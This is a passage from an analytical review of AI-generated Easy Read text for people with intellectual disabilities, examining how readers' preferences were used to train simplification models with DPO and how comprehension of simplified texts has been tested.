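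Šveřepa and El Amrani complain that many people research, write books and hold conferences about easy language without involving people with intellectual disabilities or providing a version they can read. One recent call for contributions on "easy language" was full of complicated words and sentences. Some conferences translate only the agenda and do nothing to explain the topics or make the speeches easier to follow, so readers may attend without being able to influence anything.

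### What "created in collaboration" means for EasyMaker

According to THIIS, Photosymbols created its AI tool EasyMaker "in collaboration with people with learning disabilities". The company reports that more than 100 people helped define how the tool simplifies language, organises content and represents meaning in pictures. It also asked them how they wanted to be represented in the tool's words and images, and says the work is ongoing.

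If this is accurate, the participants did more than check finished documents. Some told the company that they had given up looking for Easy Read versions because these so rarely arrived in time, which may have influenced its decision to build a fast tool. But "input" could mean anything from a single group discussion to months of choosing between drafts. The announcement does not explain how the company used people's views to change the model, whether it paid them, or whether they could have delayed the launch. It is reasonable evidence that participants helped shape the tool, but it gives no evidence that they could have rejected it.

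NDI, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, describes a workshop where participants sketched the screens and features of an Easy Read generator and worked out how people would move through it. However, the participant NDI quotes is a teacher of students with Down syndrome, and a tool that suits teachers may not suit their students.

A customer could ask Photosymbols to name one feature it changed because of participants' comments and one it dropped because they objected. Good answers would not guarantee the quality of the next document EasyMaker produces. My Life My Choice, a self-advocacy organisation, recommends EasyMaker on its *Easy read* page but tells people to check each document for accuracy, ease of understanding and suitable pictures. It also offers its own checking service.

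### Reporting back

Readers can judge their influence only if someone tells them what happened afterwards. Researchers at the University of Sheffield worked on a glossary with members of Speakup, a group of people with learning disabilities, and described the workshop in the university's *Easy Read Blog Edition*. A report to readers should also list their suggestions, with the result of each. ASAN's discussion of "special" would make two good entries, one for the word ASAN replaced and one for the phrase it kept, with the reason.

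Changes to a model are harder to see than changes to a document. The developer can show readers two unlabelled versions of the same letter, one written by the model before it was trained on their choices and one written after, and ask which is easier. If readers cannot tell the two apart, the developer should report that and find out why before asking them for more choices.

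## Training a model on readers' choices

Gao and colleagues trained three models on readers' choices, but the readers did not prefer the results. Four of the readers compared texts from the models before and after this training, and they chose the trained model's text 44% of the time. Experts in text simplification made the same comparison with models trained on their own choices, and they chose the trained model's text 57% of the time.

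The experiment had several problems that could easily have hidden a modest success, so it doesn't show that people with intellectual disabilities cannot train a model. A developer could fix most of these problems before collecting more choices.

### Where the pairs came from

Gao and colleagues describe the dataset, HF4ATS (Human Feedback for Automatic Text Simplification), as the first and largest German collection of its kind. They started with Llama 3.1 and two models that had received extra training on German text, DiscoLeo and LeoLM. All three have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

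They first fine-tuned each model on 3,600 sentences from Austrian news articles, each paired with a professional simplification. Even the original sentences were fairly easy, since they came from articles at level B1 on the European scale for language learners, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The simplifications came from articles one level lower, at A2. The models therefore learned to make small changes, so two versions of the same sentence may often have been very similar.

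Each fine-tuned model then generated 20 versions of each of 8,000 news sentences, for a total of 480,000 texts. The 13 people who chose the pairs searched these for two texts from the same model that were accurate, simple and different from each other. At least one of 15 readers and one of four experts judged each of the 3,009 pairs in the final set. The readers had mild to moderate intellectual disabilities and an average age of 27.

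The researchers left the original off the readers' screen to limit reading, so readers could not judge accuracy. In the example that Gao and colleagues print, the original is about a member of parliament who used to be treasurer of an association and will soon be his party's finance officer. One version says that the association was the party, which the original does not say. The other calls him a former member of parliament. The model would learn to write more like whichever text a reader chose. Two of the four experts could see the originals, but nobody told the annotators that their screens differed.

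### How one choice changes the model

For each pair, DPO calculates a loss, which is a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The original sentence |
| w and l | The text the reader chose (the "winner") and the one the reader rejected (the "loser") |
| π(w\|x) | The probability that the model in training writes w when it receives x |
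| π₀(w\|x) | The same probability in a frozen copy of the starting model |
| log | The natural logarithm |
| β | A setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, here 0.1 |
| σ | A function that turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that training then changes the probabilities like this:

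| | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the starting model | −20 | −19 |
| Log-probability after training | −18 | −22 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

The chosen text is now about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected text about a twentieth as likely. The bracket in the formula equals 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the loss has fallen to 0.47. This 0.62 is the model's estimate of the probability that the reader would pick the chosen text over the rejected one.

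If the reader had pressed the wrong button, the same calculation would have shifted the model just as far in the wrong direction, because DPO treats a guess the same as a firm preference.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two changes. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen text had fallen from −20 to −22 and that of the rejected text from −19 to −26. The gap would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47, although the model would be less likely to write the text the reader chose. The lost probability would go to other texts that nobody had judged.

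### What the training achieved

Gao and colleagues trained each of the three models twice, once on the readers' choices and once on the experts'. To measure success, they kept some pairs out of training and calculated the win rate, the share of these pairs in which training had favoured the text the person chose. A model that had learned nothing would score about 0.50. They also ran a final test in which people compared new texts from each trained model with texts from its starting model.

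| Model | Trained on choices by | Win rate | Chosen over starting model | BERTScore before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo | Readers | 0.52 | 44.5% | 0.905 → 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 | Readers | 0.51 | 39.5% | 0.887 → 0.876 |
| LeoLM | Readers | 0.44 | 47% | 0.905 → 0.778 |
| DiscoLeo | Experts | 0.61 | 65% | 0.905 → 0.781 |
| Llama 3.1 | Experts | 0.61 | 50% | 0.887 → 0.844 |
| LeoLM | Experts | 0.61 | 55% | 0.905 → 0.834 |

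(The fourth column averages the results of the four people who judged each model.)

None of the reader-trained models won the final test by a statistically significant margin. Gao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training with DPO can succeed for individuals and for groups. Their results support this for some of the experts. Only one reader chose the trained model's text more than half the time for any of the three models, and that reader's average across all three was 51%.

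### How often people agreed with themselves

To check consistency, Gao and colleagues aimed to show each person 40 to 45 pairs twice, with the texts in random order each time. They scored the repeats with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Someone guessing between two texts will pick the same one again about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.5. A kappa of 0.30 then means a person chose the same text about 65% of the time.

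The experts' scores ranged from 0.376 to 0.755, which means they repeated their choice in roughly 69% to 88% of cases. The ten readers who had scores averaged 0.07 and ranged from −0.045 to 0.300, which means they repeated their choice in about 48% to 65% of cases. Of the other five readers, two could not attend the sessions with repeated pairs, and the researchers left three out of the training data.

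With only 42 repeated pairs, chance alone can easily move a reader's kappa by 0.3 in either direction. The ten readers' scores are slightly closer together than one would expect if all ten were equally consistent, so the study gives no good evidence that some readers were more consistent than others.

The researchers measured agreement between different people with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle more than two judges and missing answers. The experts' alpha was between 0.25 and 0.54, depending on which model had written the pairs. The readers' alpha was between −0.02 and 0.02.

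The study can't show whether the readers had different tastes. Gao and colleagues mention diverse preferences as a possible explanation for the alpha of zero, but people who rarely repeat their own choices can't agree much with anyone else's. Even if all the readers had the same taste, their alpha would probably have been no higher than about 0.07, their average kappa.

### The right-hand button

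The readers chose the text on the left 36.65% of the time. Because the order was random, this figure should have been close to 50%, and with 3,009 pairs the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The experts chose the text on the left 47.44% of the time.

About 27% of all taps went to the right regardless of what the text said, assuming the rest divided evenly between left and right. People usually read the right-hand text last, so this may be the tendency to pick the last option that researchers have also seen in interviews. One of the readers left out of the training data almost always chose the same side. Gao and colleagues suggest that such readers did not understand the instructions or did not follow them.

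The random order kept the models from learning this habit, because each text was equally likely to appear on either side, but the taps still added noise. A person who always presses the right-hand button chooses the same text twice only half the time, which gives a kappa of about zero.

The habit alone doesn't explain the low kappa, though. If readers had ignored the text in 27% of taps and followed firm preferences in the rest, kappa would have been at least 0.5. Either some readers had an equally strong habit of choosing the left, which would have cancelled out in the total, or many of the other taps were also close to guesses.

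### What a perfect model could have scored

No model can predict a guess, so the fair comparison for a win rate is the best score that was possible. Suppose that a person follows a stable preference with probability *a* and otherwise guesses. The person follows the preference both times a pair appears with probability *a*², and in all other cases chooses the same text half the time. Kappa is then equal to *a*². A model that knew every preference would match the person's choice whenever the person followed it and half the time when the person guessed:

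best possible win rate = a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

| Person | Kappa | *a* | Best possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth most consistent reader | 0.065 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Most consistent reader | 0.300 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Least consistent expert | 0.376 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Most consistent expert | 0.755 | 0.87 | 93% |

The best possible score averages about 87% for the four experts, or 37 points above chance. Models trained on their choices scored 61%, only about 30% of the possible improvement over chance. The experts' choices were much less noisy, but the models still learned little from them, which suggests that the training method or the small number of pairs was part of the problem.

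For the readers, an average kappa of 0.07 gives a best possible score of about 63%, which is 13 points above the 50% expected by chance. Capturing 30% of those points would give a win rate of about 54%. DiscoLeo and Llama scored 52% and 51%, and with roughly 300 test pairs, either figure could be several points off by chance. Both results are about what one would expect if the readers' preferences were as easy to learn as the experts' but the readers guessed more often. LeoLM's 44% is harder to explain this way.

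The calculation also shows that DPO can learn too much from a single tap. If a reader's choice matches their real preference 63% of the time, training should stop once the model's confidence in that choice reaches 63%. In the worked example, it had already reached 62%. DPO would keep pushing it towards 100%, and beyond 63% the model would mostly be memorising guesses. A developer can change the loss to aim for 63% instead, without new data.

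### Why readers might seem to guess

A low kappa can mean that the reader pressed buttons without weighing the texts, perhaps because they were tired or the instructions were unclear. It can also mean that the two texts were nearly identical, or differed in ways that didn't matter to the reader, who then had to guess because there was no "no difference" button.

The experts' higher scores show that many pairs contained differences a trained person could see. But an expert who has learned the rules of simplified German may always prefer the version with fewer subordinate clauses, even when both are easy enough for the reader. Gao and colleagues report that readers sometimes struggled to choose because the texts were too similar or equally suitable. They don't report how often this happened, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

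This affects what a developer should do next. If readers are tired, they need shorter sessions. If the two texts are identical, the developer needs pairs that differ. If readers really don't mind which version they get, the developer can choose the more accurate one and stop asking them to compare.

### Why the texts moved away from the professional versions

BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a professional's version, fell for all six trained models. The starting models had learned to copy the professionals' style, so almost any further training would probably have lowered the score. DPO's loss also lets a model drift towards texts that nobody has judged, as in the example above. Noisy choices can make this worse because they change the model without consistently favouring one kind of text.

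Gao and colleagues measured readability with a Vienna formula that counts long words and long sentences, on which 4 means very easy and 15 very hard. All six models improved after training. The expert-trained DiscoLeo went from 6.5 to 4.0, while the reader-trained one only reached 6.2. Both lost about 0.12 in BERTScore, which measures similarity to the professional versions, so the reader-trained model moved about as far from those versions with very little gain in readability.

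The researchers interpret the fall in BERTScore as a loss of meaning, which is plausible, especially as the readers had no way to reject an inaccurate text. But the expert-trained models also scored lower, even though two of the experts could see the originals. BERTScore is also a doubtful measure for this purpose. Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2026) argue in *DETECT* that BERTScore and SARI do not adequately capture simplicity, fluency or the preservation of meaning in simplified German. A developer who sees such a fall should have someone compare a sample of outputs with the originals, for example by checking every condition and date.

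*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Russian model trained with DPO to write for foreign learners at three levels. Annotators gave the texts average scores of between 4.7 and 5 for preserving meaning at A2 and B1, but only 3.5 at A1, the easiest level, where fluency was also much worse. The ratings don't show whether DPO caused the problem, since very easy texts are harder to write by any method. They suggest that developers should check accuracy most carefully in the easiest texts, because their readers are the least able to notice errors.

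### A final test that could miss real progress

The final test used 50 pairs for each model, with the four readers' majority vote deciding each pair and ties broken at random. To be statistically significant, a trained model had to win at least 32 of the 50. Even if a model really was better, it could easily fall short:

| Share of pairs the trained model would win in the long run | Chance of at least 32 wins out of 50 | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result | Reading time per person |
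|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 13% | About 620 | 10 hours |
| 60% | 34% | About 155 | 2.5 hours |
| 70% | 86% | About 40 | 40 minutes |

(The last column uses the readers' pace in this test, 60 pairs an hour.)

Guessing makes a real improvement look smaller. Suppose the four readers had the same tastes and truly preferred the trained model's text in 70% of pairs. At their measured level of consistency, each would have chosen it about 58% of the time. After the majority vote, the model would have reached 32 wins in only about four tests out of ten.

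However, the small size of the test can't explain why the readers chose the trained model's text in only 262 of 600 judgments (44%). If the judgments were independent, chance would very rarely produce such a low number. They were not fully independent, because the same four people judged the same pairs, but the readers may well have preferred the starting models. The researchers tested only whether the trained models were better, so they could not have detected this preference.

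The comparison may also have made the trained models look better than they were. One of the people who had made the original pairs chose the texts for the final test and could reject poor ones. A sentence was used only if this person found an acceptable pair for all six models. If training had made a model produce more nonsense, this person would have removed much of it before the readers saw it.

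The experts' result depended partly on one person, who had the highest kappa of anyone in the study and could see the originals, but chose the trained models' texts only 40% of the time. Gao and colleagues treat this expert as an outlier and report the results with and without their votes. DiscoLeo won significantly either way, but LeoLM did so only when those votes were excluded. It seems odd to set aside the most consistent judge, who was also one of only two able to notice a change of meaning. The other expert who saw the originals chose the trained models' texts 61% of the time, so seeing the originals does not fully explain the first expert's choices.

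Collecting more choices might not cost much in wages. If readers judged 60 pairs an hour and were paid 10 euros an hour, judging all 3,009 pairs once would take about 50 hours and cost about 500 euros. Recruiting and supporting the readers would cost far more, but a project that has already done so could afford a much larger final test.

### Keeping only the most consistent people

Gao and colleagues also trained models on the choices of only the four readers with the highest kappa. Llama's win rate rose from 0.51 to 0.61 and LeoLM's from 0.44 to 0.58, but DiscoLeo's fell from 0.52 to 0.51. They take this as evidence that consistent choices matter more than the other factors they examined.

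The gains are partly due to an easier test. The researchers tested each of these models on choices by the same four people, who guessed less often than the full group. By the formula above, the best possible score for these four averages about 70%, compared with about 63% for the whole group. A model could therefore score higher without learning more. A fairer comparison would test the old and new models on the same choices.

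It is also doubtful that these were the most consistent readers. The fourth had a kappa of 0.065 and the fifth had 0.063, a difference that means nothing with about 40 repeated pairs. But because of it, the fourth reader, rather than the fifth, judged the final models.

If a project measured consistency well, filtering could cause a more serious problem by removing people who tire quickly, find the screen confusing or understand both texts equally well. Some of these people need easy texts the most. Gao and colleagues mention that readers may not have been invited back for reasons such as admitting that they found the task hard to understand. Readers who learn that they lose paid work by admitting confusion will stop admitting it, and the developer will miss the best warning that the instructions need changing.

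Selecting people who agree with each other removes anyone with unusual needs. It didn't help much here either, as the four readers with the highest agreement produced win rates of 0.54, 0.52 and 0.49.

Keeping every reader and collecting several judgments of the same pair is better. If each choice is right 63% of the time and readers have the same tastes, the majority of five will be right about 73% of the time. For the same work, the developer gets only a fifth as many pairs, so this makes most sense for the final test, where each result matters more.

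### Making the pairs clearer

Readers would have a clearer choice if the two texts in a pair differed more. In HF4ATS, both texts came from the same model. Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, instead collected versions of each text from four models of different types and sizes, because models differ in how they edit. A language model then picked the best and worst versions according to written principles, producing 8,000 sentence pairs without human annotators. The texts were for language learners, and no reader chose between them. A project for readers with intellectual disabilities could produce varied texts the same way but would still need people to judge them.

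They also used a different loss, which a developer could try on HF4ATS without collecting new data. It reduces the penalty on a rejected text when that text closely resembles the chosen one, so an arbitrary choice between near-identical sentences harms training less. A separate term directly rewards the model for making the chosen text more likely, which discourages it from lowering its loss by making both texts less likely.

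Making texts differ in how much information they contain is riskier. The people who made the HF4ATS pairs labelled 77.6% of them equal in information, but they seem to have used different standards. One labelled every pair equal, and another labelled 65.2% unequal. When the researchers trained only on the pairs labelled equal, all three reader-trained models had win rates below 0.50, possibly because readers' clearest preferences were about how much information a text contained. If readers tend to choose the shorter text and cannot see what it leaves out, a model trained on their choices will learn to leave information out.

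A developer can find out whether the pairs or the task are at fault by mixing some obvious pairs into every session. In these, one text could be an official sentence full of technical terms and the other a good Easy Read version of it. The developer then compares how consistently each reader chooses in the two kinds of pair:

| Obvious pairs | Ordinary pairs | Likely reason | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
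| Consistent | Consistent | The reader has real preferences | Nothing; collect more choices |
| Consistent | Near chance | The texts are too similar, or the reader does not mind | The pairs |
| Near chance | Near chance | The task does not work for this reader | The instructions, the screen or the length of the session |

A reader who fits the last row should get a better task, such as one text on the screen at a time or someone reading both aloud, and should not be dropped.

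### Rating one text at a time

Gao and colleagues propose replacing comparisons with ratings of single texts. A method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only a label of good or bad for each text. It trains a model to be more likely than the starting model to produce texts labelled good, and less likely to produce texts labelled bad. The method is named after two psychologists who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a developer can likewise give bad labels more weight than good ones. For hospital letters, it might be sensible to count a confusing text more heavily than a clear one.

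Rating one text at a time would be less tiring than comparing pairs. A reader who judges 60 pairs in an hour reads 120 texts to give 60 answers, but could give up to 120 ratings from the same reading. Readers would not have to remember one text while reading another, and they could not favour the text on the left or right.

KTO could also use answers that DPO can't. If a reader says "I do not understand either", both texts get a bad label, and if the reader understands both equally well, both get a good one. HF4ATS contains no such answers, so splitting the existing pairs into good and bad texts, the quickest option the researchers suggest, may help little. If a reader found both texts easy, splitting the pair would label one of them as bad.

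The main danger is that readers may say yes out of habit, because a model can't learn anything from a reader who calls every text easy. Including a few texts that are certainly too hard would show when this is happening.

Gao and colleagues left KTO for future research. A fair trial would have the same readers choose between pairs of texts and rate single texts, spending the same amount of time on each task. Researchers would then train a model on each set of answers and ask readers to compare the results. They should also record how many people could do each task without help. If more people can rate single texts, that would be a good reason to use ratings even if the resulting models were no better.

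### Learning from eye movements

Developers might measure how people read instead of asking them questions. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) used eye movements to make a model's stories easier or harder to read. People tend to look longer at words that take more effort to process. The researchers trained a small model on the eye movements of 107 native English speakers to predict how long readers would look at each word before moving on.

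While the main model writes, it proposes several possible continuations. The gaze model predicts the reading time for each, and the program combines the two:

total score = log-probability of the text + gaze weight × predicted reading time

A negative weight makes words that people read quickly more likely, and a weight of zero leaves the model's writing unchanged. The main model needs no further training, and developers can replace the gaze model with one based on other readers.

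In the experiment, 12 native and 12 fluent non-native speakers of English read stories that the model wrote with weights of −2, 0 and +2. Reading times changed as intended in both groups, and people rated the stories with higher weights as more difficult. Making a text harder worked better than making it easier. With weights below −3 or above +3, the model sometimes repeated itself.

Most of the effect came from choosing shorter and more familiar words. The gaze model explained 35.5% of the variation in reading times, while a formula based on word length and frequency explained 31.4%. For this purpose, eye tracking added little to what a developer could calculate from a word list. With a weight of 0, one story began by describing its heroine as always "the bridesmaid, never the bride". At −2, the idiom became a plain statement that she came second. At −5, the story used the phrase "as if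 she had a magnet on her back", an image that many readers would find confusing even though the words are short and common.

Säuberli and colleagues say they did not test the method with people who need accessible texts. Their participants rested their heads on a support while a camera recorded one eye 1,000 times a second, which some readers with intellectual disabilities would find uncomfortable or impossible. Eye movements can also identify a person, so consent to record them would have to cover more than consent to record taps on a button.

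The model might also learn from the wrong signal. The fluent readers in this study answered 94.4% of the questions about the stories correctly, so their short reading times probably meant that the words were easy. But a reader who has stopped trying to follow a letter may move quickly from word to word too, and a model trained on those reading times would learn to write more letters like that one.

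## Testing whether readers understand

A reader can pick the easier of two letters and still misunderstand both. To find out whether a letter works, someone has to compare what readers know or can do after reading it with what the letter was supposed to tell them.

### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | What it shows | What it demands of the reader | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
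| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the reader can pick out a particular fact | Understanding the question and comparing the answers | Lucky guesses and prior knowledge look like understanding |
| Retelling | What the reader took from the text | Memory, and speech or writing | People who understood but say or write little get low scores |
| Carrying out a task | Whether the reader can use the text | Handling a form, phone or calendar as well | A confusing form can make a clear letter look bad |
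| Difficulty rating | How hard the text felt | Judging one's own understanding | People may not know what they missed |
| Time to answer a question | How much effort the answer took | Steady attention and ease with the device | A quick guess looks like an easy question |
| Reading speed | How fast the reader moved through the text | Reading alone, without a break | Skipping looks like fluent reading |

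A multiple-choice question tests whether a reader understood the text only if the question itself is easy enough. In *Comparing Evaluation Techniques for Text Readability Software for Adults with Intellectual Disabilities* (2009), Huenerfauth, Feng and Elhadad looked for the best kind of question. Twenty adults with mild intellectual disabilities in New York saw 11 local news articles on a screen while software read them aloud. Each person got some articles in their original form and others simplified by an editor. The researchers then asked about the same facts in three ways. People chose from three short answers, from the same answers with a picture for each, or from "yes", "no" and "it didn't say".

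A useful question should give different results for the hard and easy versions. Scores for the two versions differed by 17% when the answers had pictures, 6% when they had only words, and 1% for the yes-or-no questions. Pictures helped little with numbers and brand names, where they were only photographs of the printed word. The difference became statistically significant only when the researchers counted picture answers for ordinary facts and word answers for numbers and names. They worked out this rule after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

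The same people also rated each article as easy, medium or hard. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the original and simplified versions, and many rated an article easy even though they had answered the questions badly.

Huenerfauth and colleagues left out six of the 20 participants because their scores were close to chance. Some had trouble concentrating that day, and one could not see the pictures well, but others may not have understood either version.

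Retelling makes guessing much harder, but someone has to decide how closely the answer matches the text. Giving readers a task comes closest to what an official letter is for and suits people who speak little, but it takes the longest to set up. A tablet can record reading times without asking the reader anything, but Huenerfauth and colleagues describe an earlier project in which adults who read poorly skimmed the text or pressed "finished" before the end.

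### An Austrian test of four measures

Säuberli and colleagues compared four of these measures in their 2024 study of 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without, most of them current or former students. The participants read on tablets with Okra, an openly available app that its developers describe in *Enabling text comprehensibility assessment for people with intellectual disabilities*.

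The 12 German texts came from capito, a company that sells simplified German. Each text had three versions: the original, capito's professional simplification and the output of a small model trained on capito's work. Everyone read each text once, four in each version. The model was far weaker than those of late 2026, so we can infer little about current models from the results, but the results are still a good guide to what the measures can do.

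After reading a text, participants rated its difficulty on a five-point scale. The text then reappeared with four questions, so they could look for the answers. Each question had four options, and three of the questions included the option that the information was not in the text.

The readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, versus 92.8% for the comparison group. Random guessing would give 25%. If these readers either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew only about 30% of the answers, even though two-thirds of the texts had been simplified.

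| Measure | Readers with intellectual disabilities | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Fewest with the originals, most with the professional versions; small differences | Most with the professional versions; slightly fewer with the model's than with the originals |
| Difficulty ratings | The model's versions slightly easier than the originals | The professional versions much easier; the model's no easier than the originals |
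| Time to answer | Slightly shorter with the professional versions; the model's no different from the originals | Longest with the model's versions |
| Reading speed | Fastest with the originals | Slowest with the model's versions |

The results for readers with intellectual disabilities are less certain than those for the comparison group. The researchers could be 90% confident of the difference in ratings, but only 80% confident of the differences in answering time and reading speed.

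Whether the model appeared to help depended on the measure. Readers rated its texts as easier, but their answering times showed no benefit. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the model's texts resembled the simplified German these readers already knew, which could make them feel easier even if they weren't. They conclude that comprehension questions were the most reliable measure for this group and ratings the least reliable.

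Reading speed would have been the most misleading measure. The readers with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words per minute, faster than the comparison group's 168, because some skipped the text, knowing they would see it again with the questions, and so recorded speeds of thousands of words per minute. The readers with intellectual disabilities went through the original texts fastest, so a developer who took speed as a sign of ease would have picked the hardest version. Slower reading in this group may have meant that people were still trying, while in the comparison group it more likely meant that the model's mistakes had slowed them down.

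The comparison group could not have replaced the readers on the questions either. All 18 of its members correctly answered the same 25 of the 48 questions, so their answers to about half of the test could not distinguish one version from another.

The model had also left out the answers to 9 of the 48 questions. Säuberli and colleagues excluded these questions from the model's results, because a reader who correctly said the information was missing would otherwise have raised the model's score. That was fair for comparing how easy the versions were to understand, but even a reader who understood everything in the model's texts could have learned only 39 of the 48 facts. An organisation testing a text before publication should count each missing fact as a wrong answer.

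The study has a further weakness. Säuberli and colleagues judged each measure by whether it showed that the professional versions were easier than the originals, which they considered safe to assume. Huenerfauth and colleagues made the same assumption about their editor's articles. If the human versions did not help these readers much, a good measure would show little difference and look like a bad one. (Capito also recruited the readers with intellectual disabilities and ran their sessions, although its own texts were the standard of comparison.)

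### Tests of newer models

Very few researchers have tested whether people with intellectual disabilities understand what newer language models write. Two recent American tests had 21 participants in total. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a randomised test with 4,563 members of the general public and concludes that models can make complex information easier to understand. That result may not hold for other readers. Murphy Odo (2025), in *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, found that AI simplification did not yet improve comprehension for people learning a second language.

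The better of the two American tests is Redmon's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *An Investigation Of The Impact Of Using Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 16 middle and high school students with intellectual and developmental disabilities read science and social studies passages, some at the level of their school grade and others that AI had adapted to the individual student. They then wrote down what they remembered. The 11 stronger readers did significantly better with the adapted passages (p = 0.016), while the five weakest showed no significant gain.

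Five students are too few to show that the method doesn't work for weak readers. Written recall is also a hard test for someone who can barely read, so some of these students may have learned things they could not write down. The stronger readers' gain also needs checking, because the same set of prompts produced both the adapted passages and the assessments to match them, and an easier assessment would raise scores even if the students understood no more.

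*Using AI for Accessible Medical Reports for Patients with Intellectual Disabilities* (Satterfield, Benson-Goldberg and colleagues) tested MTCAI, a tool that summarises doctors' reports at about a second-grade reading level. Three adults with Down syndrome and two autistic adults first went through their latest medical report. Three of the five found the section on their medicines without help, and one found the diagnosis. In a second interview they read MTCAI's summary, and all five made correct statements about their medicines and the doctor's instructions.

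The abstract of *MTCAI*, the journal article on this work, describes this as "improved comprehension". The summary probably helped, but everyone saw it second, after a researcher had taken them through the same report. The questions also differed between the two interviews. Giving half the participants the summary first would have separated the effect of the summary from the effect of practice.

The questions also have to be based on the original text, because a summary can leave out important information. In one example from MTCAI, the original warns that untreated sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, raises the risk of "stroke, heart attack, and other serious problems". The summary says that untreated sleep apnoea "can lead to more problems". A patient could answer every question about the summary correctly without learning that the condition might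 cause a stroke.

*Harnessing AI to Enhance Reading Comprehension & Learning Outcomes* (Balasubramanian, Contractor and Lemons, 2025) reports a Stanford trial of a different kind of help, in which students with intellectual and developmental disabilities gave better answers about texts when they had AI support. The AI helped them with the answers, so the scores measure what student and tool could do together. Those scores are useful if the student will always have the tool, but they don't show that anyone understood the text better.

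### How good is the human benchmark?

The evidence that human-made Easy Read helps people understand is weak, yet developers usually treat it as the standard that a model has to reach. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies published since 2006, 26 of them from the United Kingdom. The median number of participants with intellectual disabilities was seven, and the largest study had 60. Every study reported some benefit, but none found a statistically significant gain in knowledge or change in behaviour that was directly due to Easy Read. *Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Chinn and Homeyard, 2016) had already found little evidence to support Easy Read.

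Most of the favourable evidence comes from patients and health workers, who reported better understanding, more confidence and easier decisions. Only four studies tested knowledge in an experiment. Rowlands found that people answered more questions correctly after using Easy Read alone and did better still with a helper, although the helper's explanations lowered scores in 17% of cases. In the study by Dam and colleagues, people who had help answered every question correctly, but the researchers had not tested their knowledge beforehand. In a 2018 trial, participants' knowledge improved and stayed higher for six months, but supporters were present during and after the reading.

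The fourth experiment is the most rigorous. *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (Buell and colleagues, 2019) randomly divided 60 adults with intellectual disabilities into four groups. The groups read about food and health in either simple or complex language, with or without a researcher who explained the text from a script. Eight questions ranged from recall ("What foods give you energy?") to inference, such as which foods would be best for someone with a broken arm. Neither the simpler language nor the explanation significantly affected scores, but differences in how many words people knew accounted for 47% of the variation.

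This result is easy to overstate. The researchers modelled both texts on Easy Read documents from England's Department of Health, and gave them the same layout and, as far as possible, the same pictures. They therefore compared well-written Easy Read with badly written Easy Read, and no participant read an ordinary leaflet. They had also planned the trial to detect only a very large effect. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point out of 28 to a gain of more than 4 for the simpler text, and a gain of 4 points would be worth having. The average participant read at the level of a seven-year-old, while the simpler text was written for children of eight or nine, so even that text may have been too hard for many of them.

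In 16 of the 29 publications that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, at least some of the Easy Read information was also unfit for purpose, because it was inaccurate, incomplete, biased or too difficult, or broke the guidelines. Weak results from such material mean that a developer can't assume a document helps readers just because it is labelled Easy Read, but they don't show that good Easy Read fails.

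Following the guidelines more closely might not help much either, because several common rules have done poorly in tests of understanding:

- **Repeat words instead of varying them.** The Department of Health's guide says "repetition is better than variety". Fajardo and colleagues found that 28 students with intellectual disabilities did worse on texts that repeated more nouns and verbs. This was a correlation across news articles, so the repetitive articles may have been harder for other reasons.
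- **Use common words.** In another study by Fajardo and colleagues, this had no significant effect, but familiar linking words such as "because" and "so" helped readers draw inferences.
- **Simplify words and grammar.** When Saletta and Winberg did this for 20 people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, it affected how many mistakes they made reading aloud but not how well they answered questions.
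- **Avoid negatives and pronouns.** Bock and Lange found that these hardly troubled 28 German-speaking readers with intellectual disabilities. In an English study that Huenerfauth and colleagues cite, however, only 16% of participants understood sentences of the form "X but not Y".

The finding about linking words is one more reason not to split up the conditions in official letters.

González-Sordé, Soler-Vilageliu and colleagues (2026), in *Null and overt pronouns and subordinate clauses in Catalan Easy Language*, tested two more rules, on pronouns and subordinate clauses, with 26 adults with intellectual disabilities and 26 without. Breaking the rules changed participants' eye movements but not how difficult they found the texts. The researchers conclude that subordinate clauses do not significantly hinder comprehension. That would support keeping an "if" clause in a letter, but the comprehension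 questions were about the effect of pronouns. The conclusion on subordinate clauses relies heavily on difficulty ratings, which were the least reliable measure in the Austrian study.

A test of a model therefore has to include the original letter. If the model's letter does as well as the human-written one, both may be good or both may be no better than the original, and a test without the original can't show which. This is still no reason to send people the original. Many readers say they value Easy Read, and a person who can't read a standard letter at all has little to lose from an Easy Read one.

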